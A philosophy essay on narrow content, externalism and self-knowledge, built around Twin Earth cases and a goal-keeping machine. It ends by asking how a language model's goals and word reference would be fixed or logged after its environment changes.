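Block proposed in 1986 that what twins share is the role a state plays in their thinking. Suppose a thinker has a mental symbol, \*, and tends to infer P\*Q from P and Q, and both P and Q from P\*Q. It seems reasonable to say the symbol means "and". The tank-keeper's goal also has a role, which is to open the valve when combined with a low reading. That role stays the same after the journey, but it doesn't determine which liquid would fulfil the goal. Block left open whether an inner role is a kind of content or only helps to determine content.

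Fodor's 1987 account, which resembles one that Stephen White gave in 1982, defines narrow content by the job it has to do. It is a function, meaning a rule that gives one output for each input. The inputs are contexts and the outputs are wide contents. For the concept that each twin expresses with the word "water", the function *f* gives:

*f*(Earth) = H2O

*f*(Twin Earth) = XYZ

Oscar and his twin share *f*, but their thoughts have different wide contents because they come from different contexts.

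The function has no truth conditions of its own. Suppose both twins think that Lake Superior is full of water, but the lake in fact holds XYZ. Twin Oscar's thought is true and Oscar's is false, so the function they share doesn't determine whether such a thought is true. Fodor accepted this, and Stich quotes him in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* describing his view as, in a sense, a "no content" account of narrow content. For the same reason, the function alone doesn't determine whether a tank full of XYZ fulfils the tank-keeper's goal.

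### Formed there or living here

Fodor's function gives a clear answer for a thinker who has always lived in one place. For a thinker who moves, we also have to specify what the context includes. Most externalists think that moving Oscar to Twin Earth wouldn't immediately change his thoughts, so the context must include the place where he acquired his concept. White distinguished this context of acquisition from the context of occurrence, where the thought takes place.

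With two inputs, the tank-keeper's state could follow more than one rule. It might pick out the liquid the machine was built and calibrated for, or the clear liquid around the machine now.

| Formed on | Now on | "The liquid I was formed among" | "The clear liquid around here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Earth | H2O | H2O |
| Twin Earth | Twin Earth | XYZ | XYZ |
| Earth | Twin Earth | H2O | XYZ |
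| Twin Earth | Earth | XYZ | H2O |

The two rules give different results only for machines that have moved from where they were formed. When the tank-keeper arrives on Twin Earth, "the clear liquid around here" starts to pick out XYZ, while "the liquid I was formed among" still picks out H2O.

A more complicated rule might give weight to every liquid the machine has worked with, so that new groundings eventually outweigh old ones. The output could then change after years on Twin Earth, even though the machine and the rule stayed the same.

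Nothing inside the machine determines which rule is correct. Its memory contains nothing that stands for "here" or "where I was formed", and it would open the valve at the same moments whichever rule were correct. If narrow content must come from the inner state alone, the tank-keeper may have no determinate narrow content for the case of being moved.

### Two ways to imagine Twin Earth

Chalmers also wants a content that twins share, but one with truth conditions of its own. His account distinguishes two questions. The first is what water is if the liquid in our lakes turns out to be XYZ and always has been. In that case, we should conclude that water is XYZ. The second is what water would have been if the lakes had held XYZ, given that they actually hold H2O. If Putnam and Kripke are right, water would still have been H2O, and the lakes would have held something else.

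The first question treats Twin Earth as a way our own world might turn out to be. Chalmers calls a concept's pattern of answers to such questions its epistemic intension. The other question treats Twin Earth as a way things might have gone but didn't, and those answers make up the concept's subjunctive intension. Because a thought or concept has both, philosophers call this kind of theory two-dimensional semantics. For the word "water", the intensions pick out these liquids:

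| World | Epistemic intension, both twins | Subjunctive intension, Oscar | Subjunctive intension, Twin Oscar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakes hold H2O | H2O | H2O | XYZ |
| Lakes hold XYZ | XYZ | H2O | XYZ |

The twins share the epistemic intension, so Chalmers counts it as narrow content, while the subjunctive intension is wide. The epistemic intension can also determine by itself whether a thought is true. In *The Nature of Narrow Content*, Chalmers imagines a planet whose lakes hold XYZ, while a swimming pool there contains only a little H2O. If either twin learned that he was in this situation, he should conclude that his pool contains no water.

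Burge's patients, Bert and Ernie, also share an epistemic intension. Each uses "arthritis" for whatever disease the people around him call by that name. If either learned that his community uses the word for an ailment that can occur in the thigh, he should conclude that arthritis can occur there.

A complete description of a world can leave some of these questions open. If a universe contained both Earth and Twin Earth, you could know where every molecule in it was and still not know whether the liquid in your glass was H2O, because you wouldn't know which planet you were on. Chalmers therefore uses centred worlds, an idea he takes from Quine and Lewis. A centred world is a possible world with a marked individual and a marked time, which stand for "I" and "now".

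Lewis proposed in 1979 that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who thinks "I am hungry" ascribes the property of being hungry. Everyone who thinks this ascribes the same property, although one person's thought may be true and another's false. The property corresponds to the set of centred worlds in which the marked individual is hungry at the marked time. In Lewis's view, the self-ascribed property is the only content a belief has, and wide content is a by-product of how we report beliefs.

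Applied to goals, this could mean that the tank-keeper aims to have the property of standing beside a tank full of whatever clear liquid is around it. Its goal would then be like the goal of the clerk who obeys whoever is mayor. But it could instead aim to have the property of standing beside a tank full of the liquid in the environment where it was formed. Lewis's proposal makes the content a property without determining which property this machine aims to have.

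Chalmers's account gives more guidance, at least for people. In his Twin Earth case, the liquid has always been XYZ, so the case doesn't cover a traveller. But we can ask Oscar, on his first night there, to suppose that he grew up among H2O and that someone moved him yesterday. He would probably conclude that water is the liquid back home. This suggests that what his concept refers to depends on where he formed it. The tank-keeper, a valve controller, can't consider such a supposition. Chalmers allows us to imagine that a thinker reasons better than it does, but the tank-keeper doesn't reason about its past at all, and whatever reasoning we added would determine the answer.

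### Wanting to be taller

Chalmers writes mainly about beliefs, and says in a note that desires are more complicated. His example is someone who wishes to be two inches taller. The height that would fulfil the wish depends on the person's actual height. Someone who is 68 inches tall wants to be 70, while someone who is 66 inches tall wants to be 68.

For a belief, it is enough to ask of each centred world whether the belief would be true if that world were the real one. The same method gives the absurd result that no world fulfils this wish to be two inches taller, because nobody can be two inches taller than their own height in the same world. A person who is 68 inches tall in a world would also have to be 70 inches tall there.

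The content of the wish therefore has to take two inputs, the way things are and the way things might become. The tank-keeper's goal could have the same form. It would favour outcomes in which the tank holds H2O if the goal was formed where the liquid was H2O, and XYZ if it was formed where the liquid was XYZ. In that case, even with a complete account of a goal's narrow content, we would still need facts about the world to know what the goal requires.

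### Stalnaker and Block

Robert Stalnaker argued in 1989, in "On What's in the Head", that we shouldn't assume narrow content exists. Exact twins share everything internal, including the weight of their brains, but it doesn't follow that anything they share is content. In his view, the claim that we can classify beliefs and desires without mentioning the environment is a speculative hypothesis about how minds work.

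In 1982 Dennett suggested that we find out how the world is from a creature's point of view by asking which environments the creature is best fitted for. This method would work for cats and dogs, and it could even work for the tank-keeper, which is equally well fitted to any planet where a liquid of the right density comes out of the pipe. Stalnaker objected that being fitted for a world is not the same as believing one is in it. A baby's reflex to jerk its hand away from something hot is useful only where heat does damage, but the baby needn't believe that heat is damaging.

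Ned Block raised a problem for Fodor's function, and later pressed it with Stalnaker against Chalmers. To find out what Oscar's thought "water is wet" would be about in some other context, we have to imagine that thought in that context, so we need to know what makes it the same thought. There are three obvious options:

- We could keep only its physical form, as if it were a sentence in the brain. But a sentence of that form could mean that dogs have fur, so the function would give wild results.
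- We could also keep its wide content. But then it would be about H2O everywhere, including on Twin Earth.
- We could keep its narrow content. But narrow content is what we were trying to find.

Chalmers replies that his account evaluates Oscar's actual thought, without having to put it anywhere else. We ask whether Oscar should accept that thought if he learned that a certain world was his own. I think this answers the objection for Oscar, but it doesn't help with the tank-keeper, which can't accept or reject anything.

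We could hold everything inside the machine fixed. That rules out the strangest results, but not all of them. Someone could wire an exact copy of the tank-keeper to a tank of seawater in an aquarium, and the function would presumably give seawater for that context. The narrow content of the machine's goal would then be little more than "keep up the level of whatever this float is in".

### Mirror Man

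The most sustained attack on narrow content is *Narrow Content* (2018), a book by Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne. They accept that twins' corresponding thoughts can always be assigned the same content, since one could assign a single content to every thought anyone ever has. But they doubt that any such assignment would be useful.

In *Précis of narrow content*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020) call an assignment of contents to thoughts narrow if it always gives two thoughts the same content when they are alike in themselves and in how they relate to the rest of the thinker's inner life. To be useful, the assignment should at least help determine whether each thought is true, which raises the question of what else we must specify besides the content.

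1. It isn't enough to specify the world. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia adapts from the book, two exact duplicates sit in identical offices, and each thinks "I am in room 250". Only one of them is. Their thoughts have the same narrow content and occur in the same world, so we must also specify the thinker.
2. The world and the thinker aren't enough either. Loop Lady's inner life repeats itself exactly, over and over. A thought she has in one cycle may be true, and the matching thought in another cycle false, so we must also specify the time.
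3. Even these three aren't enough. The left half of Mirror Man's brain is a mirror image of the right half, and he has two matching thoughts at once, each of which he would express as "That is human". One is about a person on his left and is true. The other is about a wax figure on his right and is false. The world, the thinker and the time are all the same.

A centred world consists of just a world, a thinker and a time, so if the argument works, centred worlds can't give narrow content the truth conditions that Lewis and Chalmers wanted. One could also specify which thought is in question, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply that this makes things too easy. We could then give every thought the same content and still get every truth value right, so the content would contribute nothing.

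Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, calls the argument a "formidable stumbling-block" for internalists, but there have been many replies. Chalmers and Jerzak suggest that mirror images aren't exact duplicates, since a left hand differs from a right hand. Anandi Hattiangadi suggests that Mirror Man's two hemispheres are in effect two thinkers. These replies address only the Mirror Man example and don't apply to some others in the book. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five ways of interpreting the case and argues that internalism survives on all of them. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, thinks the book is wrong to treat thoughts that involve words like "I" and "that" in the same way as other thoughts.

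Chalmers has also proposed a weaker form of internalism, in which content may depend on which particular thinker and thought are involved, as long as these are internal. Exact duplicates could then differ in content. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne suspect that this view is too permissive to be interesting, but it may be all an internalist needs in the case of the tank-keeper. The machine that arrives on Twin Earth is the same machine that left Earth, not a duplicate, and it is in the same state, so a content that depended on its identity would survive the journey too.

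### Same narrow goal, different results

Even if narrow content exists, two agents can share a narrow goal and bring about different things. Suppose two cold hikers have one blanket between them, and each wants to be the one wrapped in it. Their goals have the same narrow content, but at most one can get what they want. Similarly, a tank-keeper on Earth fills its tank with H2O, while an identical tank-keeper on Twin Earth fills its tank with XYZ.

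An engineer can therefore use narrow content to predict whether the shipped machine will respond to its gauge as before, but she could already have found that out by comparing its memory before and after the journey. To decide whether XYZ counts as success, she must choose between the context in which the machine was formed and the one it is in now. Dretske's theory uses the period when the machine was learning, if it ever learned, while Dennett's looks to whoever is using it now. Narrow content can't settle which theory is right, and so can't settle the question about goals, because we need one of the theories to determine the function's output.

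This doesn't make the choice arbitrary, since builders can sometimes make it in advance. Suppose they seal a small sample of H2O inside the casing and add an instrument that closes the valve if whatever comes through the pipe doesn't match the sample. The machine now carries part of its original context, and any exact duplicate would have to contain H2O as well. On Twin Earth, the machine would shut out the XYZ and leave the tank empty.

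## Whether a moved mind could notice that its goal has changed

With a sealed sample, the tank-keeper could tell that the liquid in its pipe was different, but not whether its goal had also changed. Oscar has no such sample and can only consult his own mind. People usually assume that they know what they want without investigating anything, but if externalism is true, it isn't obvious how they can.

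### Judgements that make themselves true

In 1988 Burge answered this worry by pointing to a special kind of judgement. Suppose Oscar thinks, "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." He can't think this without thinking that water is wet, so the judgement is true because he makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such judgements self-verifying. They stay true after a switch because each contains the thought it describes. If "water" has come to express a concept of XYZ, it does so in both the thought and Oscar's judgement about it.

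The guarantee covers only Oscar's judgements about what he is thinking at that moment, where "thinking" means just having something in mind, whether or not he believes it. As Kraay explains, Boghossian limits it in this way because you can be wrong about a belief you have held for years, or about what you were thinking a moment ago. You can also judge that you fear something when you don't.

Burge's point therefore doesn't automatically extend to standing goals. Oscar has wanted a pond for twenty years, mostly without thinking about it. When he says "I want a pond full of water", he certainly has a thought about such a pond, but that thought may not have the same content as the plan he made on Earth.

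On Gibbons's broader account, wanting the water to be boiling causes you to believe that you want this, and the belief inherits its content from the desire. So if Oscar's old plan produces his report, the report is about the same liquid as the plan. If he instead infers what he must want from the hole he has dug in his garden, the report may draw on a newer concept. Similarly, the tank-keeper's report inherits the content of its goal if the machine produces the report from the state that controls the valve, but not if it just plays a recording.

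Even a report that inherits its content correctly doesn't help anyone notice a change. An engineer could ask the machine every year what its goal is and hear the same sentence each time, and every report could be true even if the goal had changed between the fifth year and the sixth.

### The memory argument

Boghossian argued in *Content and Self-Knowledge* that self-verifying judgements aren't really knowledge. Applied to Oscar, his argument is:

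1. If Oscar forgets nothing, he still knows years later whatever he knew on Earth.
2. Oscar forgets nothing.
3. Years after the move, he doesn't know that he once thought that water is wet.
4. So he didn't know it on Earth either.

The third premise assumes that a concept of XYZ has replaced Oscar's concept of water, so he can't form the thought he would need to remember. Boghossian concluded that the only explanation for Oscar's ignorance is that he "never knew" what he was thinking. If so, Oscar presumably didn't know what he wanted either, even before he left Earth.

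One reply is that knowing something requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives. A driver who sees a barn normally knows that it is a barn, even if she couldn't tell it from a painted barn front, but she wouldn't know this in a district full of such fronts. Ted Warfield argued in 1992 that secret switches are usually as irrelevant as fake barns, so ordinary people can know their own thoughts. Boghossian had already objected that switches are relevant for someone in danger of being switched. Warfield answered that this shows only that such a person may lack self-knowledge, not that externalism deprives everyone of it.

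The barn example also casts doubt on the first premise. Anthony Brueckner pointed out that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver who knows that there is a barn nearby may stop knowing it when she enters the district of fake barns, even though she still believes it and it is still true.

Warfield's reply is convincing when applied to most people, who have no reason to fear a switch, but it doesn't help with the tank-keeper, because someone really has shipped the tank-keeper to another planet.

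Ludlow rejected the first premise for a different reason. He held that a thinker's present surroundings fix the content of memories, so he thought Oscar could lose an old thought without anything going wrong in his head. The loss needn't harm him. If he learned on Earth that people can drown in water, his memory will now be that they can drown in XYZ, which is just as dangerous. De Sá Pereira (2016), in *A Defense of Presentist Externalism*, also holds that the content of a memory depends on the surroundings at the time of recall. Kraay accepts that Ludlow's view answers the argument but finds it unacceptable because Oscar could no longer remember any of the thoughts about water he had on Earth.

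Brueckner suggested that losing a thought in this way is forgetting, which would make the second premise false. Nagasawa (2005), in *Externalism and the memory argument*, argues that Boghossian's argument uses "forgetting" in more than one sense. In an example of Kraay's, a botched lobotomy wipes out much of what a patient knew, but we wouldn't say that she had merely forgotten it. Oscar forgets nothing in the sense that he has had no ordinary lapses, but the first premise is plausible only if forgetting includes every way memory can fail.

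### Preservative memory and stored goals

Burge rejected the third premise. On his view, memory normally preserves both the content of an earlier thought and the thinker's attitude towards it, because a causal chain links the memory to the original thought. After twenty years on Twin Earth, Oscar can still remember a thought about H2O and know what he was thinking. But he lacks comparative knowledge, meaning he can't tell by reflection whether a given thought is about H2O or XYZ.

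In *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*, Mulnix quotes Burge as accepting that even a traveller who has learned about the switches may need to know about the surroundings to work out which liquid yesterday's thought was about. Mulnix argues that externalism is compatible only with weak kinds of self-knowledge. Whether or not that is right in general, noticing that a goal has changed requires comparing past and present thoughts, and Burge concedes that self-knowledge alone may not be enough for that.

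If memory preserves goals in the same way, the plan Oscar made on Earth is still about H2O. In that case his goal hasn't changed, so he has no change to notice. But much of his other thinking is now about XYZ, and he can't tell that it no longer matches the goal. If he dropped the plan and later made another in the same words, he might not remember replacing it.

A locked record in the tank-keeper's memory seems an even better case of preservation, because nothing has disturbed it since the builders wrote it. But preservation can only keep content the record already had. It also can't show whether the machine's new owners have given it a different goal by putting it to a new use, as Dennett would allow.

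Whether human memory preserves content is partly an empirical question. Richardson argues that both proponents and critics of the memory argument have overlooked the science of memory, and uses that science to defend externalism. The defense includes a theory of what episodic memories (memories of particular events) represent.

Psychologists have long regarded remembering as partly reconstruction. In experiments that Frederic Bartlett published in 1932, English readers who retold a Native American story tended to change its canoes to boats. If Oscar similarly rebuilds his plan from familiar ideas each time he recalls it, some of its original content may be lost. These findings don't apply to a machine that reads the same stored bits each time.

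Heal also denied that memories change content after a move, but for a different reason. She argued that a slow switch would probably never be complete, and that the traveller confuses two natural kinds.

### An argument about two singers

A thinker who confuses two things may combine thoughts about both in a single argument. Boghossian's best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* sets out, concerns Peter, an opera fan who once saw Pavarotti swim in Lake Taupo in New Zealand. Someone secretly moves Peter to Twin Earth, where he buys Twin Pavarotti's new albums and reads his interviews. Eventually he reasons:

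1. Pavarotti has been swimming in Lake Taupo.
2. Pavarotti is the man I heard singing yesterday.
3. So yesterday I heard a man sing who has been swimming in Lake Taupo.

Peter's argument is invalid because its first premise comes from his memory of Pavarotti, while its second is about Twin Pavarotti. He has used one name in two senses, but the argument looks valid to him, and he can't discover the mistake by reflection.

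The problem extends beyond names. *The transparency of mental content revisited* (Boghossian, 2010) gives an example in which Peter remembers a lake on Earth, looks at a lake on Twin Earth and concludes that there is water in both.

Peter doesn't seem irrational, only badly informed. Boghossian, in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, thinks that a theory of rationality should keep these failings apart. If scientists secretly put someone's brain in a vat, many of that person's beliefs about their surroundings will be false, but they can still be perfectly reasonable. Externalism seems to turn Peter's lack of information into a mistake in logic. Boghossian presents the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

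- A rational person can avoid simple fallacies by reflection alone.
- Peter can't avoid simple fallacies by reflection alone.
- Peter is fully rational.

Some philosophers have denied that Peter commits a fallacy. Michael Tye held that Peter's new concepts completely replace his old ones. Burge allowed that Peter has both sets of concepts, but argued that memory keeps a word's content constant within a piece of reasoning, so Peter's whole argument is about one singer. Boghossian objected that whichever premise Peter happened to think of first would then determine which singer the argument is about.

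Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria deny that Peter is fully rational. On their view, being rational is partly a matter of luck, and Peter is unlucky. In *Unsafe reasoning*, Faria points out that even a simple argument has a valid form only if certain empirical conditions hold, and that we could learn only from experience whether they do.

In a 2012 book, Mark Sainsbury and Tye instead deny that a rational person can always avoid fallacies by reflection. Suppose you hear that all reindeer have four legs and that Rudolph is a reindeer, so Rudolph has four legs. If the speaker used "Rudolph" for a reindeer in the premise and for a man in the conclusion, the argument is invalid. But you aren't irrational to accept it if you have good reason to think there is only one Rudolph. The most natural description of Peter is also that he accepts an invalid argument without being irrational.

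### From a fallacy to a failed goal

The same mistake can lead to action. Suppose Oscar's plan for a pond has kept its original content, while his beliefs about his garden hose are about XYZ. He reasons:

1. I want my pond to be full of water.
2. If I turn on this hose, my pond will be full of water.
3. So I'll turn on this hose.

Oscar's desire is about H2O, while his belief is about XYZ. The belief is true, and he acts on it by turning on the hose, but this does nothing to achieve his goal.

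Afterwards he looks at the pond, correctly thinks that it is full of "water", and concludes that he has what he wanted. This conclusion rests on the same equivocation, so checking his work only reinforces the mistake, and he might repeat it with more ponds.

The practical case strengthens the objection to Burge's account of reasoning. If Oscar's word "water" must have one content throughout, it is about either H2O or XYZ. If it is about H2O, his belief about the hose is false and his goal remains unfulfilled. If it is about XYZ, his belief is true and the pond fulfils his goal. It is hard to accept that getting what he wants could depend on whether he thought first of the pond or of the hose.

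A compatibilist, who thinks that externalism leaves room for self-knowledge, can explain Oscar's error differently. Robert Stalnaker describes John, who sees the bow of one ship and the stern of another in a harbour and takes them for one ship. John thinks that this ship is an aircraft carrier and that this ship is British, and concludes that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour. Stalnaker suggests that John relies on an unstated, false premise, that the two ships are the same. With that premise the argument is valid, so his error is factual.

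Similarly, Oscar may be assuming that the liquid from the hose is the liquid he wanted. If so, he knows what he wants and reasons well, but is wrong about what comes out of the hose.

Boghossian objects that we can't credit people with every premise that would repair their reasoning. Someone who gives an incomplete proof of Fermat's last theorem doesn't presuppose a missing result just because they would accept it after enough instruction. Boghossian adds that Peter, who doesn't know he has two concepts of "water", couldn't deliberately judge that one liquid is the other. If he had the thought by accident, he would take it for the trivial thought that water is water.

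These objections are less damaging than they look. Boghossian allows that Peter could think "this is that" while referring to each liquid in turn. Oscar could likewise wonder whether the stuff from the hose is the same as the stuff he swam in as a child. If asked, he would say at once, without any instruction, that it is, and he acts as if it is. That is a good reason to credit him with the assumption, which he could also test if he had a sample from Earth.

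### What could reveal the change

Michael McKinsey and others argue against the view that externalism is compatible with self-knowledge. Suppose Oscar knows by reflection that he is thinking about water, and knows from philosophy that only people with a certain kind of history can think about water. He could then deduce that he has that kind of history, but it seems absurd that anyone could learn such a fact just by thinking.

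One of several externalist replies is that nobody has shown by reflection alone which histories would give a person the concept of water. Burge's work suggests, for example, that someone living alone in a place without water could still form the concept by hypothesising the H2O molecule.

Even if the deduction worked, it wouldn't reveal a change of goal. If a concept of XYZ had replaced Oscar's concept of water, he would go through the deduction in the same words and reach a true conclusion about his history with XYZ, without learning that his words once meant something else.

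Looking more closely at the inner state doesn't help either. Gibbons notes that even if introspection worked like a brain scanner, it would reach only a thought's intrinsic properties. Comparing the tank-keeper's memory with a copy made before the journey has the same limit, because it compares only vehicles. Even a mismatch wouldn't show that the goal had changed, since a technician might have stored the same goal elsewhere in the memory or in a new format.

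Sanford Goldberg argued that people don't know what they are thinking if they recognise more than one relevant interpretation of their own words and have nothing to help them choose one. If someone told Oscar only that secret switches happen, he would have a reason to investigate. He could still make self-verifying judgements, but he couldn't say which liquid they concerned.

To learn more, he would have to investigate the world and its history. Imagine an inspector who finds the tank-keeper on Twin Earth. A chemical test shows that the tank holds XYZ, and shipping papers show that the machine came from a place where tanks hold H2O. The inspector now knows that the machine has moved, but not whether its goal has changed. The evidence she needs next depends on which theory of content is right:

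| What fixes the goal | What the inspector should look for |
|---|---|
| The builders' use of "water" | Their design notes and what they meant by the word |
| The job for which the present owners chose the machine | The contract and the owners' reasons for buying it |
| What the machine learned to respond to | Records of what was in the tank while it was learning |
| The balance of its encounters with each liquid | A history of where it has worked, and for how long |

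If all these records point to H2O, the inspector can be fairly confident that the goal is still about water. If they conflict, she has to decide which theory is right, and more chemistry won't help. If the goal's content is indeterminate, she can't learn which liquid the goal is about even from a complete history, though the history may help her understand why there is no answer.

Oscar could do much of this investigation himself by testing the liquid and tracing his own past. A tank-keeper that could learn and keep records might do the same. The strictly fixed machine couldn't, even with the right instruments, because it couldn't retain one result long enough to compare it with the next.

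## Neural networks with fixed weights in a changed environment

Most neural networks in use today are more adaptable than the strictly fixed tank-keeper but less so than Oscar. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another. Developers adjust the weights during training and usually freeze them before release. A language model with frozen weights can still read instructions, look things up and keep notes, so a lot about it can change.

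Suppose the tank-keeper's owners replace its circuits with a language model trained on text written on Earth. An engineer puts the sentence "keep the tank full of water" in its prompt. The model receives gauge readings as text and replies with commands to the valve. Then someone ships the whole system to Twin Earth.

### Where a network's goals are

Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones. Your belief that Paris is the capital of France is a standing attitude, because you hold it even when you are asleep. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's standing attitudes would be in its weights and its active ones in its activations, the temporary values that its units take while it processes an input.

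The new tank-keeper doesn't fit this division neatly, because its goal is in the prompt. If the engineer deletes the sentence about the tank, the tank-keeper loses the goal, although its weights stay the same. The weights supply more general habits, such as following instructions, and whatever the model has learned about how people use the word "water". Even an internalist should therefore check both the prompt and the weights before concluding that the goal is the same.

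For an externalist, that isn't enough either. Chalmers wants researchers to build "thought logging" systems, which would list a network's beliefs and goals over time. Externalism is an obstacle to this, because the right entries may depend on facts outside the network. Chalmers offers three ways to cope:

- Give the interpreter facts about the environment as well as the network. It may not be obvious which facts matter, and some may be unknown.
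- Log only narrow content.
- Use environmental facts where they are available, and elsewhere use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

Chalmers thinks such descriptions usually lose little explanatory power, but they could mislead an engineer about what counts as success. After the move, the log would record a goal that XYZ fulfils, even if the engineer's sentence was about H2O. The entry would be the same before and after the move, so it would give the engineer no reason to suspect a problem.

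Existing tools have a similar limit. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which Chalmers discusses, Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. They found a pattern of activity that occurred when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the pattern, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. The pattern's causes are evidence of the information it carries, and its effects are evidence of how the model uses it. Many theories of content rely on information, use or both. But if Twin Earth had a twin bridge, researchers there could get the same results from a copy of the model and conclude that the pattern represents their bridge, so the tests wouldn't show which group was right.

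### An externalism for machines

Cappelen and Dever think that looking inside a network won't explain its content, just as examining a banknote's threads or molecules won't explain its value, which depends on what people do with it. But they also think existing externalist theories depend too much on features peculiar to humans. For example, Kripke's speakers intend to use a name as others do, and human vision may represent snakes partly because our ancestors had to avoid them. Neural networks have no such ancestors, and Cappelen and Dever don't want their theory to require such intentions. They look for a more general pattern, of which the human case is only one example.

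In their theory, training fixes what a network's output refers to, as the first naming fixes what a name refers to. Their imaginary credit-scoring program, SmartCredit, learns from old cases that people have labelled "high risk" or "low risk". Its weights change according to how well its output matches the labels. This process "anchors" its output to the property of being high risk.

Suppose a programmer, Pat, mislabels three safe borrowers as high risk. If the program's output is about whatever the labelled cases really have in common, it is about being high risk or being one of those three people, but if it is about the property Pat meant to mark, it is just about being high risk. It is hard to believe that three clerical errors could change what the output is about, so Pat's intentions seem to matter. They would matter for water too. Every sample in a training set on Earth would be both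 H2O and a clear liquid, so the samples alone would not settle which property the output is about.

Even the rule for scoring errors may matter. Suppose the program gives a probability of 0.01 that a borrower is high risk, and the borrower is high risk. One common rule, the Brier score, gives this penalty:

(1 − 0.01)² + (0 − 0.99)² = 1.9602

If the program had output 0.001, the penalty would have been 1.9960, less than 2% higher. Another common rule, log-loss, takes the negative logarithm of the probability, so the same change would raise the penalty from 2 to 3, or by 50%. Log-loss therefore pushes a program harder to avoid confident mistakes. If SmartCredit tends to make such mistakes about bitcoin speculators, the choice of rule might affect whether its output means "high risk" or "either a bitcoin speculator or high risk".

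Cappelen and Dever choose between such readings by preferring the theory of content that gives interpreters the most knowledge. Like Evans, they hold that a body of information refers to its dominant source, but they think dominance depends on what interpreters care about. A fixed system's stored information could therefore come to refer to something else if interpreters' interests changed, even if the information itself stayed the same.

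If this applied to goals, the tank-keeper might come to want XYZ because the people around it had become interested in XYZ. It is plausible that a credit score's meaning depends on its users' interests, since the score exists to inform people, but this is less plausible for a goal. Two inspectors might care about different liquids, and it would be strange if the machine's goal depended on which of them was reading its reports. Cappelen and Dever leave many such cases open. They suspect the answers will depend on decisions people make as they get used to these systems, perhaps over the next century. This view is close to temporal externalism.

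### Words with a history

Language models are a special case, because they learn from words that already refer to things. Sceptics think this doesn't help the models know what the words mean. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* describes a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which a superintelligent octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It can imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly, but Bender and Koller argue that it doesn't know what the word means, because it can't connect the word to the world.

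Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply with Kripke's point that people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. In their example, Luke's only source on Peano is a sentence that wrongly credits him with one of Gödel's proofs. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano. Ants that happened to trace it in sand would say nothing about anyone. Unlike the ants, Luke has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model's training text has the same kind of history, whether or not the model has access to it.

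If this is right, the new tank-keeper's word "water" refers to H2O when the tank-keeper leaves Earth, and the journey doesn't change the history of the text it learned from. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that language models belong to a linguistic community. A speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have one. They also accept that a model's training data may connect it to many communities, which could make it indeterminate what its words refer to. If a model was trained on both American and British cookery books, for example, it isn't clear which plant its word "chicory" refers to.

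Koch goes further and argues that names and many other words in a model's output inherit their reference from the training data even if the model has no mental states. This makes the conclusion less useful for questions about goals, because the tank-keeper's report that its tank is full of water could be about H2O even if the machine had no goals. Koch, like Mandelkern and Linzen, is concerned with what a model's words refer to, not with what the model itself means by them.

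### Oxygen and bats

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects to what he calls "naive externalism", the view that a word's history is enough to fix what it refers to. A good explanation of why "water" refers to H2O should include something that distinguishes H2O from the alternatives. The word's history distinguishes H2O from XYZ, which was never around when people on Earth used the word, but not from oxygen, which every sample of water contains.

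Deferring to chemists doesn't help, because they don't use "water" only for pure samples of H2O. They also use it when they ask for a glass of drinking water. Even in the laboratory, a chemist who needs a warm bath will accept any ordinary mixture of isotopes, while one running a sensitive experiment may not. Ostertag doubts that a naive externalist can explain which of these uses everyone else defers to.

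This is a form of the qua-problem, and it applies to people as well as machines. For language models, there is a fairly good answer. A model that has learned how people use "water" will apply the descriptions "freezes at 0°C" and "contains hydrogen" to water but not to oxygen. This pattern of use rules out oxygen as the referent, and history rules out XYZ. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require some ability to draw the right inferences, and see no reason why models should lack it. This answer doesn't work for the original tank-keeper, because it draws no inferences about water.

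*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) also combines history with use. Rhee accepts that a chain of past uses can connect a model's words to things, but thinks that reference also involves a "referential profile", a pattern of descriptions, distinctions, inferences and corrections. Training turns the traces of these profiles in human writing into numerical relations, and the context determines which of them are active. This lets a model distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee regards a model's reference as derivative because it depends on people's dealings with the world. In 1750 the profile for "water" would have been the same on Earth and Twin Earth, so only its history could have made the word refer to different substances.

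In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a word's meaning on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions, and that language models don't have the right kind of intentions. When Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she means the animal, that is what she has said, even if all her listeners think she means the sports equipment. She needn't plan this consciously, as long as her concept of the animal explains why she says "bat".

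Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has no such concepts. It splits text into fragments that often aren't words, and it encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat is relevant. If it intends anything, it intends to predict the next fragment. Its output seems meaningful only because readers treat it as if a competent speaker had written it. They agree with Cappelen and Dever that readers should choose the interpretation they can learn most from, but don't see why this should determine what the output really means.

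The claim about encoding is the weakest part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument. A model starts with the same code for "bat" in both uses, but its later layers combine that code with the surrounding text. A model writing about flying mammals will mention wings, not cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this is a statistical pattern and not a concept, but then the dispute is about what it takes to have a concept.

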